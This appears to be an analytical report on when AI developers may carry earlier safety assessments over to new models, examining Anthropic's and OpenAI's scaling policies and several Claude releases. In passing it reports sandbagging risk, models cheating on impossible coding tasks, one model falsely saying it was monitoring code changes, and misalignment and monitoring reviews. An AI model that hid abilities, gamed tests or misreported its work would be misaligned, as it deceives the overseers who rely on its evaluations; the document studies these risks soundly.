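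Better attacks provide more evidence than extra prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign has a 90% chance of getting harmful output from a dangerous model and a 10% chance with a safe one. A single failed campaign provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, also get more from a limited test. They estimate how likely each query is to produce the bad behavior, measure how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add queries, and extrapolate. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

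All of this applies to one unchanged system in unchanged use, and a new model breaks that condition. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works out how much an old safety record should count after a change. In its example, a self-driving car has driven safely through winter and now faces summer. The car is the same, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under the most cautious assumptions that the assessor's beliefs allow, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count as much as about 120 clean summer ones. There is no reason to expect the same ratio for language models, and a retrained model seems a bigger change than a new season. Still, the example shows that an old record can count in part.

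Salako and colleagues found that more evidence of an old system's safety can eventually lower confidence in its replacement. They set a target of at most one failure in 100 million runs and assumed 95% confidence that the new system was no worse than the old one. Additional failure-free runs of the old system at first raised confidence in the new one, but after roughly half a billion runs that confidence began to fall. A record that long shows that the old system is extremely reliable, which makes it harder to match, but it doesn't reduce the remaining 5% doubt about the new one. Confidence falls because their method deliberately assumes the worst case that the stated beliefs permit. Even without that assumption, at some point collecting more evidence about the old model helps a developer less than checking whether the new one really is at least as safe.

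### Why "it can't" expires before "we can stop it"

Which of the six premises matter most depends on why the reference model was safe. Goemans and colleagues distinguish three reasons a developer can give: inability, meaning the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards; control, meaning safeguards prevent the harm; and trustworthiness, meaning the model could do the harm but consistently won't. In 2024, they wrote that developers relied largely on inability.

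The inability argument is the simplest of these and in some ways the strongest. If a model can't help anyone build a weapon, it doesn't matter for that risk whether somebody jailbreaks it or steals its weights. A developer that carries such a conclusion forward can almost ignore safeguards. But the conclusion then depends heavily on the premises about capability and elicitation, and both get harder to defend over time. Companies release new models largely because they are more capable, and users keep finding ways to get more out of existing ones with better prompts, tools and extra training. An inability argument can therefore fail through ordinary progress, without anyone making a mistake.

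Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a one-year allowance for this reason, and the allowance for a successor should be only what remains of that year. If a developer assesses a model in January and releases a similar one in October based on that assessment, the new model has about three months left. Restarting the year with each release would repeat the problem of the moving reference model, with dates instead of scores.

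An argument from safeguards already assumes that the model is dangerous without them, so a gain in capability doesn't directly refute it. The developer can also maintain safeguards while the model is in use, by retraining a classifier when a new jailbreak appears or banning the accounts that exploit it. It is much harder to remove an ability from a model that people already rely on. Goemans and colleagues want a developer to have an emergency plan for taking the model offline if the argument fails, but they admit that the developer would have strong incentives not to use the plan. A developer can't withdraw a model whose weights are public.

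Safeguards don't always last longer than inability. They need maintenance, and a single good jailbreak can defeat them overnight, whereas abilities usually grow over months. If the weights are public, users can strip out many safeguards, and inability may be the only argument available. So the claim that inability expires sooner describes what usually happens with a model that its developer hosts and maintains.

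Inability arguments are also vulnerable to sandbagging, which means a model deliberately doing badly on a test, and comparison with an earlier model can make this problem worse. Goemans and colleagues thought sandbagging very unlikely for the models of 2024, but in 2026 Kaur treated it as a real possibility. A new model that hid its abilities in this way would look weaker than its reference model, and so might get a lighter assessment.

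When a successor crosses the threshold, the developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to do serious harm. It needs a new argument, usually based on safeguards. The earlier assessment may be little help, because nobody had much reason to test how well the safeguards would hold against a determined attacker while the model seemed unable to do serious harm.

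## How developers decide that a new model needs full assessment

A conclusion about what a model can't do goes out of date, so a developer needs a rule for when to test again. Anthropic compares each new model with models it has already assessed, while OpenAI mostly asks whether a new model might reach a fixed level of danger. Both companies leave a lot to their executives' judgment.

### Anthropic's numerical rule

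Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a simple schedule for testing models for dangerous capabilities. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an October 2024 LessWrong post that quotes the schedule, Anthropic would test after every fourfold jump in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to pick up gains from better tools and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). A late test could be serious because, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before the next capability level.

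The three-month interval lasted about a year. Anthropic (2026) admits in its public log of policy changes that one round of tests finished three days late. It adds that staff used the delay to improve elicitation, and that some tests still lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic concluded that the short interval led teams to test often rather than well, and it doubled the interval to six months in October 2024.

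The revised rule had two stages. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. It counted as notably more capable if it met at least one of two conditions:

- On automated tests in risky domains, it had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute.
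- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a comprehensive assessment at will. If neither condition held and the officer did not order one, no further testing was required.

Effective compute measures a model's performance in terms of training computation. If a new pretrained model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with four times the training computation, its effective compute is four times as large. This holds whether the gain came from a bigger training run or a better algorithm. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question. It had no comparable measure for improvements made after pretraining, so it measured those in months instead.

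Anthropic's own estimates give an idea of how much could change between comprehensive assessments. According to a footnote in the October 2024 policy, also quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, training computation for frontier models grew 4.2 times a year. Better algorithms were worth roughly another 2.8 times, and post-training another 3 times. Computation and algorithms together make almost a twelvefold increase a year. At that rate a fourfold increase takes a little under seven months, so the two conditions would usually have been met at about the same time. Six months of post-training gains would multiply the total by about 1.7. A model that narrowly missed both conditions could therefore be worth almost seven times the effective compute of the last one that Anthropic had fully assessed. These are rough averages for 2018 to 2024, and Anthropic described the post-training figure as an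 informal estimate.

The comprehensive assessment was supposed to leave room for such gains. It had four parts:

1. Anthropic mapped the most likely and most damaging routes to harm, including who might attempt them and which missing ability held them back.
2. It ran tests and checked that a poor result reflected the model's ability rather than a badly designed test.
3. It tried to elicit dangerous help from a version without safety training, using resources that a realistic attacker would have.
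4. It forecast how far further training and elicitation might improve the results before the next round.

To pass, a model had to be unlikely to reach a threshold even after ordinary improvements in widely available techniques. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and strengthen its protections. Anthropic aimed to finish the assessment within about a month. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

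If a model was "just barely below" a threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger protections were ready. This limit was optional, and the policy did not define "just barely below".

### The argument over "routinely"

Anthropic committed to making its preliminary assessments "routinely". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that this sets no deadline. For example, if Anthropic checked every two months, it might check 5.5 months after the last comprehensive assessment, find that six months hadn't passed, and not check again until 7.5 months. The paper argues that Anthropic should simply commit to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

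A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that the policy already contained that promise, and found the complaint contradictory. Another commenter thought Anthropic had meant to specify when an assessment starts rather than when it ends, because the old rule was awkward for anyone who didn't know how long the tests would take. On that reading too, the six months did not limit the time between finished assessments.

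The critic accepted that Anthropic surely intended no more than six months, and mostly objected that the loose wording made the company's commitment unclear. This seems right. A month or two of delay made little difference while models were far from the thresholds, but an outsider couldn't have used the text to show that Anthropic was late. The word "routinely" was still in the policy in May 2025.

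The post also makes the more basic objection that, as models become more dangerous and progress speeds up, it is less reassuring to hear that a developer tested some model within the past six months and found a safe margin. Testing the final version before release would be better evidence, but the author acknowledges that such tests delay the release and so give the company a reason to rush the tests.

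### A calendar and a judgment

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding its thresholds harder to apply. It reported that ruling out that a model could automate a junior AI researcher's work was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore promised, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to report on the risk of sabotage by the model itself for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5.

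Two weeks after publishing the first of these reports, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new one, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), has no effective-compute trigger. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and on some that only its staff use. Between reports, it must publish a separate discussion if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those in the latest Risk Report. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, but the policy sets no deadline for making that determination.

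Anthropic (2026) said in announcing the rewrite that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy adds that Anthropic dropped the numbers partly because it could not yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. The policy therefore calls for a strong argument that the risk is low, without prescribing how to make it.

Requiring a Risk Report every six months was an improvement. A model on sale has to appear in a report even if nobody thought it was a big step when it came out, so a series of small steps can't go unexamined indefinitely. Outsiders can also easily see whether a report has come out on time, whereas they couldn't tell whether a "routine" internal check had been done.

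Risk Reports also cover more of the assumptions behind a comparison with an earlier model. The version 2 trigger concerned capability alone, and Anthropic re-approved its stronger safeguards on a separate schedule, at least once a year. A Risk Report has to describe each model's capabilities, behavior and safeguards, and explain any notable changes to the safeguards since the last report. A developer that weakened a classifier without retraining the model would have no reason to run a capability test, but it would have to mention the change in a Risk Report.

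Anthropic gave up a definite standard in exchange. Nobody can calculate whether a model is "significantly more capable", so a skeptical employee or auditor has a weaker basis for objecting. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the rewrite on the Effective Altruism Forum, anticipates anger at the move away from "hard commitments" but points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. The old number was also less firm than it might seem, because it depended on a measure that Anthropic had not finished developing and that outsiders couldn't reproduce.

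The bigger loss may be that meeting the condition no longer leads to a comprehensive assessment with the four parts listed above, as it did under version 2. Under version 3, it leads to a published analysis of how the new model changes earlier conclusions. Anthropic may run just as many tests for that analysis, but it has no fixed list to work through. In a Risk Report, it can also assess similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping.

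Timing is another weakness. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, allows a Risk Report to describe the company's models as of a cut-off date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made this change so that staff could be thorough without having to add last-minute news. But a model released just after the cut-off date has to wait for the next report, which could be about seven months away. At the 2026 pace, Anthropic might release several more models in that time. If it withdrew one of them before the next cut-off date, that model might never appear in a Risk Report.

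Decisions still rest with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They need explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too. The trust can also ask for an external review. At least 200 employees see each report without redactions, so a fair number of informed people could notice a weak argument, though none of them is independent of the company.

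### Which earlier models count

During 2026, Anthropic also changed which models it compares a new release with. In February, a new release needed its own analysis if it was significantly more capable than the models in the most recent Risk Report. Anthropic refined the rule for these individual analyses in May, according to the changelog, and by July the comparison was with "all models" whose relevant risks it had publicly analysed, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or another document.

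The July wording avoids repeated analysis. Suppose Anthropic analyses a very strong model in a system card and six weeks later releases a weaker one that is still well ahead of anything in the last Risk Report. The weaker model would need a fresh analysis under the February wording but not under the July wording, which makes sense if Anthropic has ranked the two models correctly.

The disadvantage is that the reference can now move with every system card. In the earlier example, each release gains 9 points and only a gain of at least 10 counts as significant. Suppose a Risk Report covers a model that scores 60. Anthropic then releases a model that scores 69, which it analyses in a system card, and later one that scores 78. Under the February wording, the last model needs an analysis because it is 18 points above the reference. Under the July wording, it is only 9 points above the model in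 the system card, so no analysis is needed. The next Risk Report has to cover both new models if they are still available, which limits the drift to a few months.

The July wording also leaves unclear how much analysis a model needs before it can serve as a reference. It lists three kinds of risk (chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research) and joins them with "or". Taken literally, this means a model can serve as a reference even if Anthropic has analysed only one of the three. Anthropic could then skip a new weapons analysis for a later model because it was no more capable than a model examined only for misalignment, though Anthropic probably doesn't intend this.

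### OpenAI's fixed thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies less on comparisons between models. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks of that threshold. A Safeguards Report is OpenAI's internal account of how protections limit a given risk. The thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has a High threshold, for abilities that significantly increase existing dangers, and a Critical threshold, for abilities that create unprecedented dangers.

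OpenAI gives four examples of what the framework covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release;
- any agentic system, meaning one that acts with some independence, that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff use it;
- a change in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights or allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply;
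- an incremental update or distilled model (a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one) with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability.

The third example covers something that a capability comparison would miss, because the model itself may not have changed at all.

OpenAI has to run a set of automated tests on every covered model. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders, reviews the results. If the scores are low enough, the group can recommend no further action. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, but the board can reverse it.

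OpenAI always runs automated tests on a covered model but may skip the more demanding deep dives. It explains that it can now release better models more often and needs tests it can run often enough to match that pace, with "periodic deeper dives" to validate them. But it doesn't say how often the deep dives must happen. If an automated test stopped reflecting real danger, several models in a row could pass it before anyone noticed.

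Fixed thresholds protect against gradual drift. If a series of small improvements takes a model past a threshold, it counts as having crossed it, however little it improved on its predecessor, provided that OpenAI tests it. This condition matters most for incremental updates, because OpenAI has to notice an unexpected jump in capability before the framework requires the tests that would measure it. A model that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from one below the High threshold also ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. This is sensible for a smaller copy, but fine-tuning can add skills as well as change style.

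OpenAI carries more forward for safeguards. It expects most deployments to need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing beyond what it prepared for earlier deployments. GPT-4.5's jailbreak score showed that an inherited safeguard may need retesting on the new model.

Developers can also change the list of thresholds. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-4.5's persuasion risk as medium. In April it removed persuasion from the framework, along with the "low" and "medium" ratings, and said it would handle persuasion through usage policies and investigations of misuse. A successor could therefore be more persuasive than GPT-4.5 without being tested for it under this framework.

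In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how it meets new legal requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Under the new framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI may also run "lighter-touch" tests, for example when it releases an updated model, to find out whether the model needs new protections or a new report.

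The second exemption could apply often. If a more capable model came out every two months, the next one would be less than a month away on about half of the decision dates. The new model would get its own report, but people could keep using the old one even though nobody had updated its report.

The table compares the main rules.

| Policy | What prompts a fresh look | Reference | Regular timing | Who decides | What the developer may skip |
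|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Last comprehensively assessed model | "Routine" preliminary checks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | All further testing, if the model is not "notably more capable" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Public release of a "significantly more capable" model | All models with publicly analysed risks | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A separate analysis between Risk Reports |
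| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold not already addressed | Fixed capability thresholds | Before each covered deployment | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Deep dives, if automated scores are low |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Reason to think the earlier safety judgment no longer holds | The model's existing report | Decision every six months | OpenAI, with no particular body named | The update, in any of three exempt cases |

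OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would again revise its Preparedness Framework, this time to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. It was still using the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity for the first time.

The August changes include a different kind of trigger, based on a named model. OpenAI now requires its new monitoring system for certain training runs and tests that involve tools whenever the model is "of Sol capability or higher" (Sol is another OpenAI model). Anthropic's promise about models that clearly exceed Opus 4.5 worked similarly. A named model is a suitable threshold for a safeguard meant to apply to all stronger models from then on. But, like any fixed reference model, it soon stops being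 useful for deciding which new models need the most thorough testing.

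## Releases assessed by comparison with an earlier model

Between August 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic released three models that it assessed partly by comparing them with earlier models: Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Each time it ran automated tests on the new model and skipped slower studies with people, because it had already assessed a reference model more thoroughly. This argument was strong for Opus 4.1 but much weaker for Opus 5, because Anthropic was less sure about the reference model and because Opus 5 and the reference model had similar scores on most tests.

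| | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reference model | Opus 4 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 for weapons and automated research, Fable 5 for alignment |
| What Anthropic tested | Biology, coding and hacking by automated tests; conduct and safeguards in shortened form | Biology and hacking by automated tests; conduct and safeguards; everyday use by staff | The same areas as for Opus 4.8 |
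| What it took over | Outside evaluations; findings from studies with people | Chemical risk; findings from studies with people; most of the verdict on automated research | Findings from studies with people |

### Claude Opus 4.1

Opus 4.1 came out about three months after Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), it met neither condition for a comprehensive assessment, so the policy required no new tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic ran some automated ones anyway to check its assumptions. It published no estimate of effective compute, so outsiders had to judge from scores like these whether the step was really small:

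| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology questions | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| First long virology task | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Second long virology task | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Speed-up of AI training code | 2.99× | 2.84× |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |

Small differences in both directions are about what one would expect from two similar models. The creative biology scores have a margin of error of 0.09, nine times the gap between them. The software result is a little less reassuring, because Opus 4.1 closed about two-fifths of the gap between Opus 4's score and Anthropic's threshold of 50%, or 21 problems. Some of that gain may be noise, but two more gains of the same size would have passed the threshold.

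Anthropic did not run uplift trials on Opus 4.1, have human experts attack it, survey staff about it or ask its government partners to repeat their testing. It said the partners' work on Opus 4 was still relevant. It also expected the two models to behave alike because of how it had built Opus 4.1, so it looked only for large changes in behavior. An automated auditor ran 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, and Opus 4.1 cooperated with flagrant misuse about a quarter less often than Opus 4. On some tests, Opus 4.1 was slightly more likely to cheat at coding tasks.

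The addendum also corrects two errors in the original report on Opus 4. One concerned impossible coding tasks, where testers tell the model not to cheat and count how often it does. Anthropic had published a rate of 5% for Opus 4, but the correct figure was 19%. Opus 4.1 scored 18%. Anyone who compared the new score with the published one would have wrongly concluded that the cheating rate had more than tripled, and an error in the other direction could have hidden a real increase. Developers should therefore run the old model again alongside the new one, or at least recheck its results.

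Anthropic made its main argument about misalignment later, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report, published in October, concluded that the risk of catastrophe from the deployed models' own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the argument covered Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and Anthropic also applied it to future models within a specified scope. Setting the scope in advance is better than deciding at each launch whether the new model seems similar enough, because the limits stay the same from one release to the next.

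### Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic mainly compared Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview because Mythos Preview was stronger than Opus 4.8's direct predecessor and had been through the full set of tests, including uplift trials and expert attacks. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier and that the weapons conclusion it had reached about Mythos Preview also applied to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic ran five kinds of automated biology test and published 21 scores each for Opus 4.8 and the earlier model. Opus 4.8 scored lower on 16, the same on three and higher on two. Anthropic skipped the work that needs human participants, which one critic of the system card wrongly described as a decision not to test.

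For chemical weapons, Anthropic relied entirely on comparing Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview. Experts who tested Mythos Preview had found that it saved time by summarising the literature but made careless errors that would lead to failure. Anthropic did not repeat this expert testing for Opus 4.8. It argued that the experts' findings set an upper limit on how much Opus 4.8 could help, because the new model performed no better overall on the biology tests or on one test of organic chemistry. This is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from biology rather than chemistry, and the experts had assessed how a model reasons through a long task, not how many questions it answers correctly.

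#### Two tests that went the other way

The critic's better point is that the argument holds only if Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview in any way that matters, and Opus 4.8 did better on two tests. Anthropic gave a reason for discounting each result.

One test asks a model to design DNA fragments that would get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believed the difference arose because its grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. If so, the scores don't show which model is better at this task. Anthropic said it doesn't use the test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

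In the other test, a model studies RNA sequences with measured scores and predicts how new ones will rank. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. Across all sequences, Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 and Mythos Preview 0.768. Anthropic added a measure covering only the top 5%, reasoning that a scientist would make only the few most promising designs. On that measure, Mythos Preview scored 0.214 and Opus 4.8 scored −0.029, which is no better than guessing.

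This is a sensible reason, though it would be more convincing if Anthropic had chosen the measure before seeing the results. A developer that looks for a new measure only when the new model outperforms the reference model will tend to find differences in the reference model's favor. Anthropic kept using the measure for later models, so it doesn't seem to have been a one-off excuse.

#### A threshold that changed between assessments

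Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against the old wording of its higher weapons threshold and Opus 4.8 against the new wording. A critic argued that the new wording raised the threshold, so a model that falls below it might still have crossed the old one.

The texts that Anthropic printed side by side only partly support this. The old wording required a model to "significantly help" people such as an expert-backed team with moderate resources. The new wording sets a higher bar for ability, because the model has to replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. But it sets a lower bar for damage, because it includes weapons comparable to COVID-19, while the old threshold concerned weapons far more damaging than that.

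The change matters most for people who already have expertise. Anthropic concluded about Mythos Preview, and repeated for Opus 4.8, that the model gave only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons. Anthropic was uncertain how much the model might speed up the work of people who already had the skills. An expert-backed team seems to belong to this second group, and significant help to such a team would have counted under the old wording. Under the new wording, speeding up experts doesn't count unless the model can also stand in for a specialist they lack, so Anthropic's remaining uncertainty mattered more under the old threshold. Early results from unfinished tests made Anthropic somewhat more confident, but it published none of them with the card.

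#### A public model compared with a restricted one

Opus 4.8 was generally available, whereas most people could not use Mythos Preview. The finding that Opus 4.8 "does not advance the frontier" therefore shows little about what its release made available to the public, for which the natural comparison is with Opus 4.7, the model it replaced. In a test of turning known Firefox crashes into working attacks, Opus 4.8 without safeguards fully succeeded in 8.8% of trials, about seven times the 1.2% rate of Opus 4.7 but far below the 70.8% rate of Mythos Preview. With safeguards on, neither Opus model succeeded, so the case for releasing Opus 4.8 depended on the safeguards as well as on the comparison with Mythos Preview.

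Anthropic accounted for the wider access in its misalignment assessment by considering two dangers it had not assessed for Mythos Preview: that the model might undermine research at other AI developers, or distort decisions inside governments. It conceded that it could monitor outside organisations much less well than its own staff. For these dangers, it switched its reference model to Opus 4.7, which was already public, and judged that the gain in capability was too small to increase the risk significantly.

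#### Automated research

Anthropic wrote that its conclusions about whether Mythos Preview could automate AI research "carry over directly" to Opus 4.8. It placed Opus 4.8 between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on a combined index of test scores, using 11 tests instead of the usual 25. It didn't repeat its staff survey, but it collected examples of the model's mistakes from about 5,600 working sessions. In one session, the model repeatedly said it was monitoring a set of code changes when nothing was monitoring them. Such examples are good evidence that the model can't replace a senior researcher but, as Anthropic acknowledged, they don't show whether it speeds up research despite its faults.

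Anthropic also said that Opus 4.8 did not change the assessment in its February Risk Report. According to METR (2026), that report argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model" was very low. Opus 4.8, however, was more capable than Opus 4.6. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's review came out about three weeks before Opus 4.8. The comparison with Mythos Preview could still be right, but the February report added little support for it.

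### Claude Opus 5

It was unclear whether Opus 5 or Mythos 5 was more capable. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Opus 5 also did slightly better on the RNA task, and it matched or beat Mythos 5 in every version of a test about which modified virus shells will assemble. On Anthropic's combined index, Opus 5 scored 162.1, nominally the highest the company had measured, and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, but the margins of error overlap almost completely.

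Anthropic nevertheless judged Mythos 5 the stronger model for developing new weapons, and so concluded that Opus 5 was below the higher threshold. It based this partly on a small protein-design experiment, which it called "additional evidence". Each model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan a campaign on its own and produce 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 ran once and delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 ran twice. One run produced 17 unranked designs after it stopped trying to distinguish the two proteins, and the other produced no designs and gave no output for the last eight hours. Anthropic says Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work.

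Three runs are weak evidence that Mythos 5 is the better model. If every run had the same chance *p* of success, the chance that the single Mythos 5 run succeeds and both Opus 5 runs fail would be *p*(1 − *p*)². This is highest when *p* is one third, where it equals 4/27, or about 15%. So the result favors Mythos 5, but two equally good models could easily have produced it. The Opus 5 runs also used an early snapshot rather than the finished model, and Anthropic acknowledges that it had not repeated the experiment at scale.

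A longer version of the RNA task provided some better evidence in the same direction. Anthropic ran each model eight times on this version, in which models could study eight earlier attempts and improve on them. Opus 5 scored slightly below Mythos 5 on every measure but one. It seems likely that Mythos 5 was better at long, open-ended work, though probably by less than the protein experiment suggests.

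Even a real weakness of this kind may be a poor basis for a safety conclusion. Opus 5 seems to have had much of the necessary skill but wasted time on checking. A user might fix that with a better prompt, or with a simple program that stops the model after an hour of checking. An attacker could also avoid the problem by breaking the work into short, well-defined tasks, which Anthropic says Opus 5 excels at. The weakness still provides some protection, because dividing the work sensibly takes some of the expertise that the threshold concerns.

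The reasoning is also partly circular. Anthropic left out trials with human participants because it ranked the new model below Mythos 5, yet those trials would have been one of the best ways to check the ranking, because they show how people and models work together over many hours. Anthropic had run such trials on Mythos 5 weeks earlier, so it had results to compare with. It also had doubts about its verdict on Mythos 5, which left less margin for error in the ranking.

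#### Where Anthropic looked again

Anthropic relied less on Mythos 5 when it assessed automated research. It applied the same two criteria directly to Opus 5: whether the model could replace Anthropic's researchers, and whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. Staff had used Opus 5 extensively and did not think it was close to replacing them. Internal measures also showed no jump when they began using it. Anthropic could no longer rely on its old set of research tasks because Opus 5, like other recent models, beat the top human thresholds on all but two of them.

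This method is better than simply reusing an earlier model's verdict, but it depends on how Anthropic interprets figures that it publishes only in part. METR later saw much of the company's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models, which included Mythos 5, had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If Mythos 5 had crossed it, Opus 5 probably had too, since Anthropic called the two comparable in this area.

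Anthropic tested Opus 5's cybersecurity capabilities directly. On a set of browser vulnerabilities, it produced 99 complete attacks, compared with 132 for Mythos 5 and two for Opus 4.8. This is much stronger evidence for ranking it below Mythos 5 than three protein runs are. The comparison also depends heavily on the reference model, since Opus 5 is somewhat weaker than Mythos 5 but far stronger than the last Opus model. Anthropic gave Opus 5 safeguards close to those on Fable 5.

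### The case for testing some releases less

Anthropic said it left out studies such as uplift trials mainly because they were unlikely to change its conclusion. This makes sense when time is limited, since its experts could do more good by testing a stronger model or designing a better test. Anthropic gave a similar reason for not fixing the faulty DNA test sooner. It already protected new public models as if they had crossed the lower weapons threshold, so it had prioritized better tests for the higher threshold.

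For Opus 4.1, Anthropic also said that automated tests give fast and repeatable results. A developer can run an automated test hundreds of times, whereas a trial with a few dozen people may be too small to detect a slight difference between two models. Developers can't learn much about the next model from tests on which every recent model gets nearly full marks.

A comparison with an earlier model is more persuasive when the earlier model was far from the threshold. With Opus 4.1, even a fairly large error in the comparison would have left the model well below the higher biological threshold, and a trial with human participants would probably have confirmed what Anthropic already believed. With Opus 5, even a small error could have changed the conclusion. The trial's cost was about the same for both models, but it was more likely to change the conclusion about Opus 5. A developer that bases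 the amount of testing only on whether a model advances the frontier will miss this difference.

Anthropic also uses comparisons to justify applying protections. It had already chosen to treat Sonnet 4.6 as past the lower weapons threshold, and it treated Opus 5 the same way because Opus 5 was broadly more capable. An error in this comparison would lead to unnecessary protection and annoy some customers, whereas wrongly ranking Opus 5 below Mythos 5 could lead to too little protection. It makes sense to accept weaker evidence for the first kind of comparison than for the second.

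### METR's October review and the models that follow

On 14 August 2026, three weeks after releasing Opus 5, Anthropic published its second Risk Report. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Opus 5's system card had rated the risk "very low" on the grounds that the model was no more capable than Fable 5 and behaved no worse. Some of the increase may reflect an unreleased model, which Anthropic calls Model 2, rather than a reassessment of Fable 5. But the July system card gave readers no warning that the assessment it relied on was about to change.

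The same summary reports that Anthropic discovered a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and that it raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. In the earlier card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic had called that risk "very low" because of its safeguards and referred readers to the February Risk Report for its reasons. An undetected fault in a safeguard undermines every later assessment that assumes the safeguard works, even if the comparison between the models is accurate.

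Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also uses experience with earlier models as evidence that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. It supports the same claim with the company's training methods, experiments with deliberately bad training, and alignment tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If that happened, experience with earlier models would be least reliable for the new models that differed most from them.

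In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

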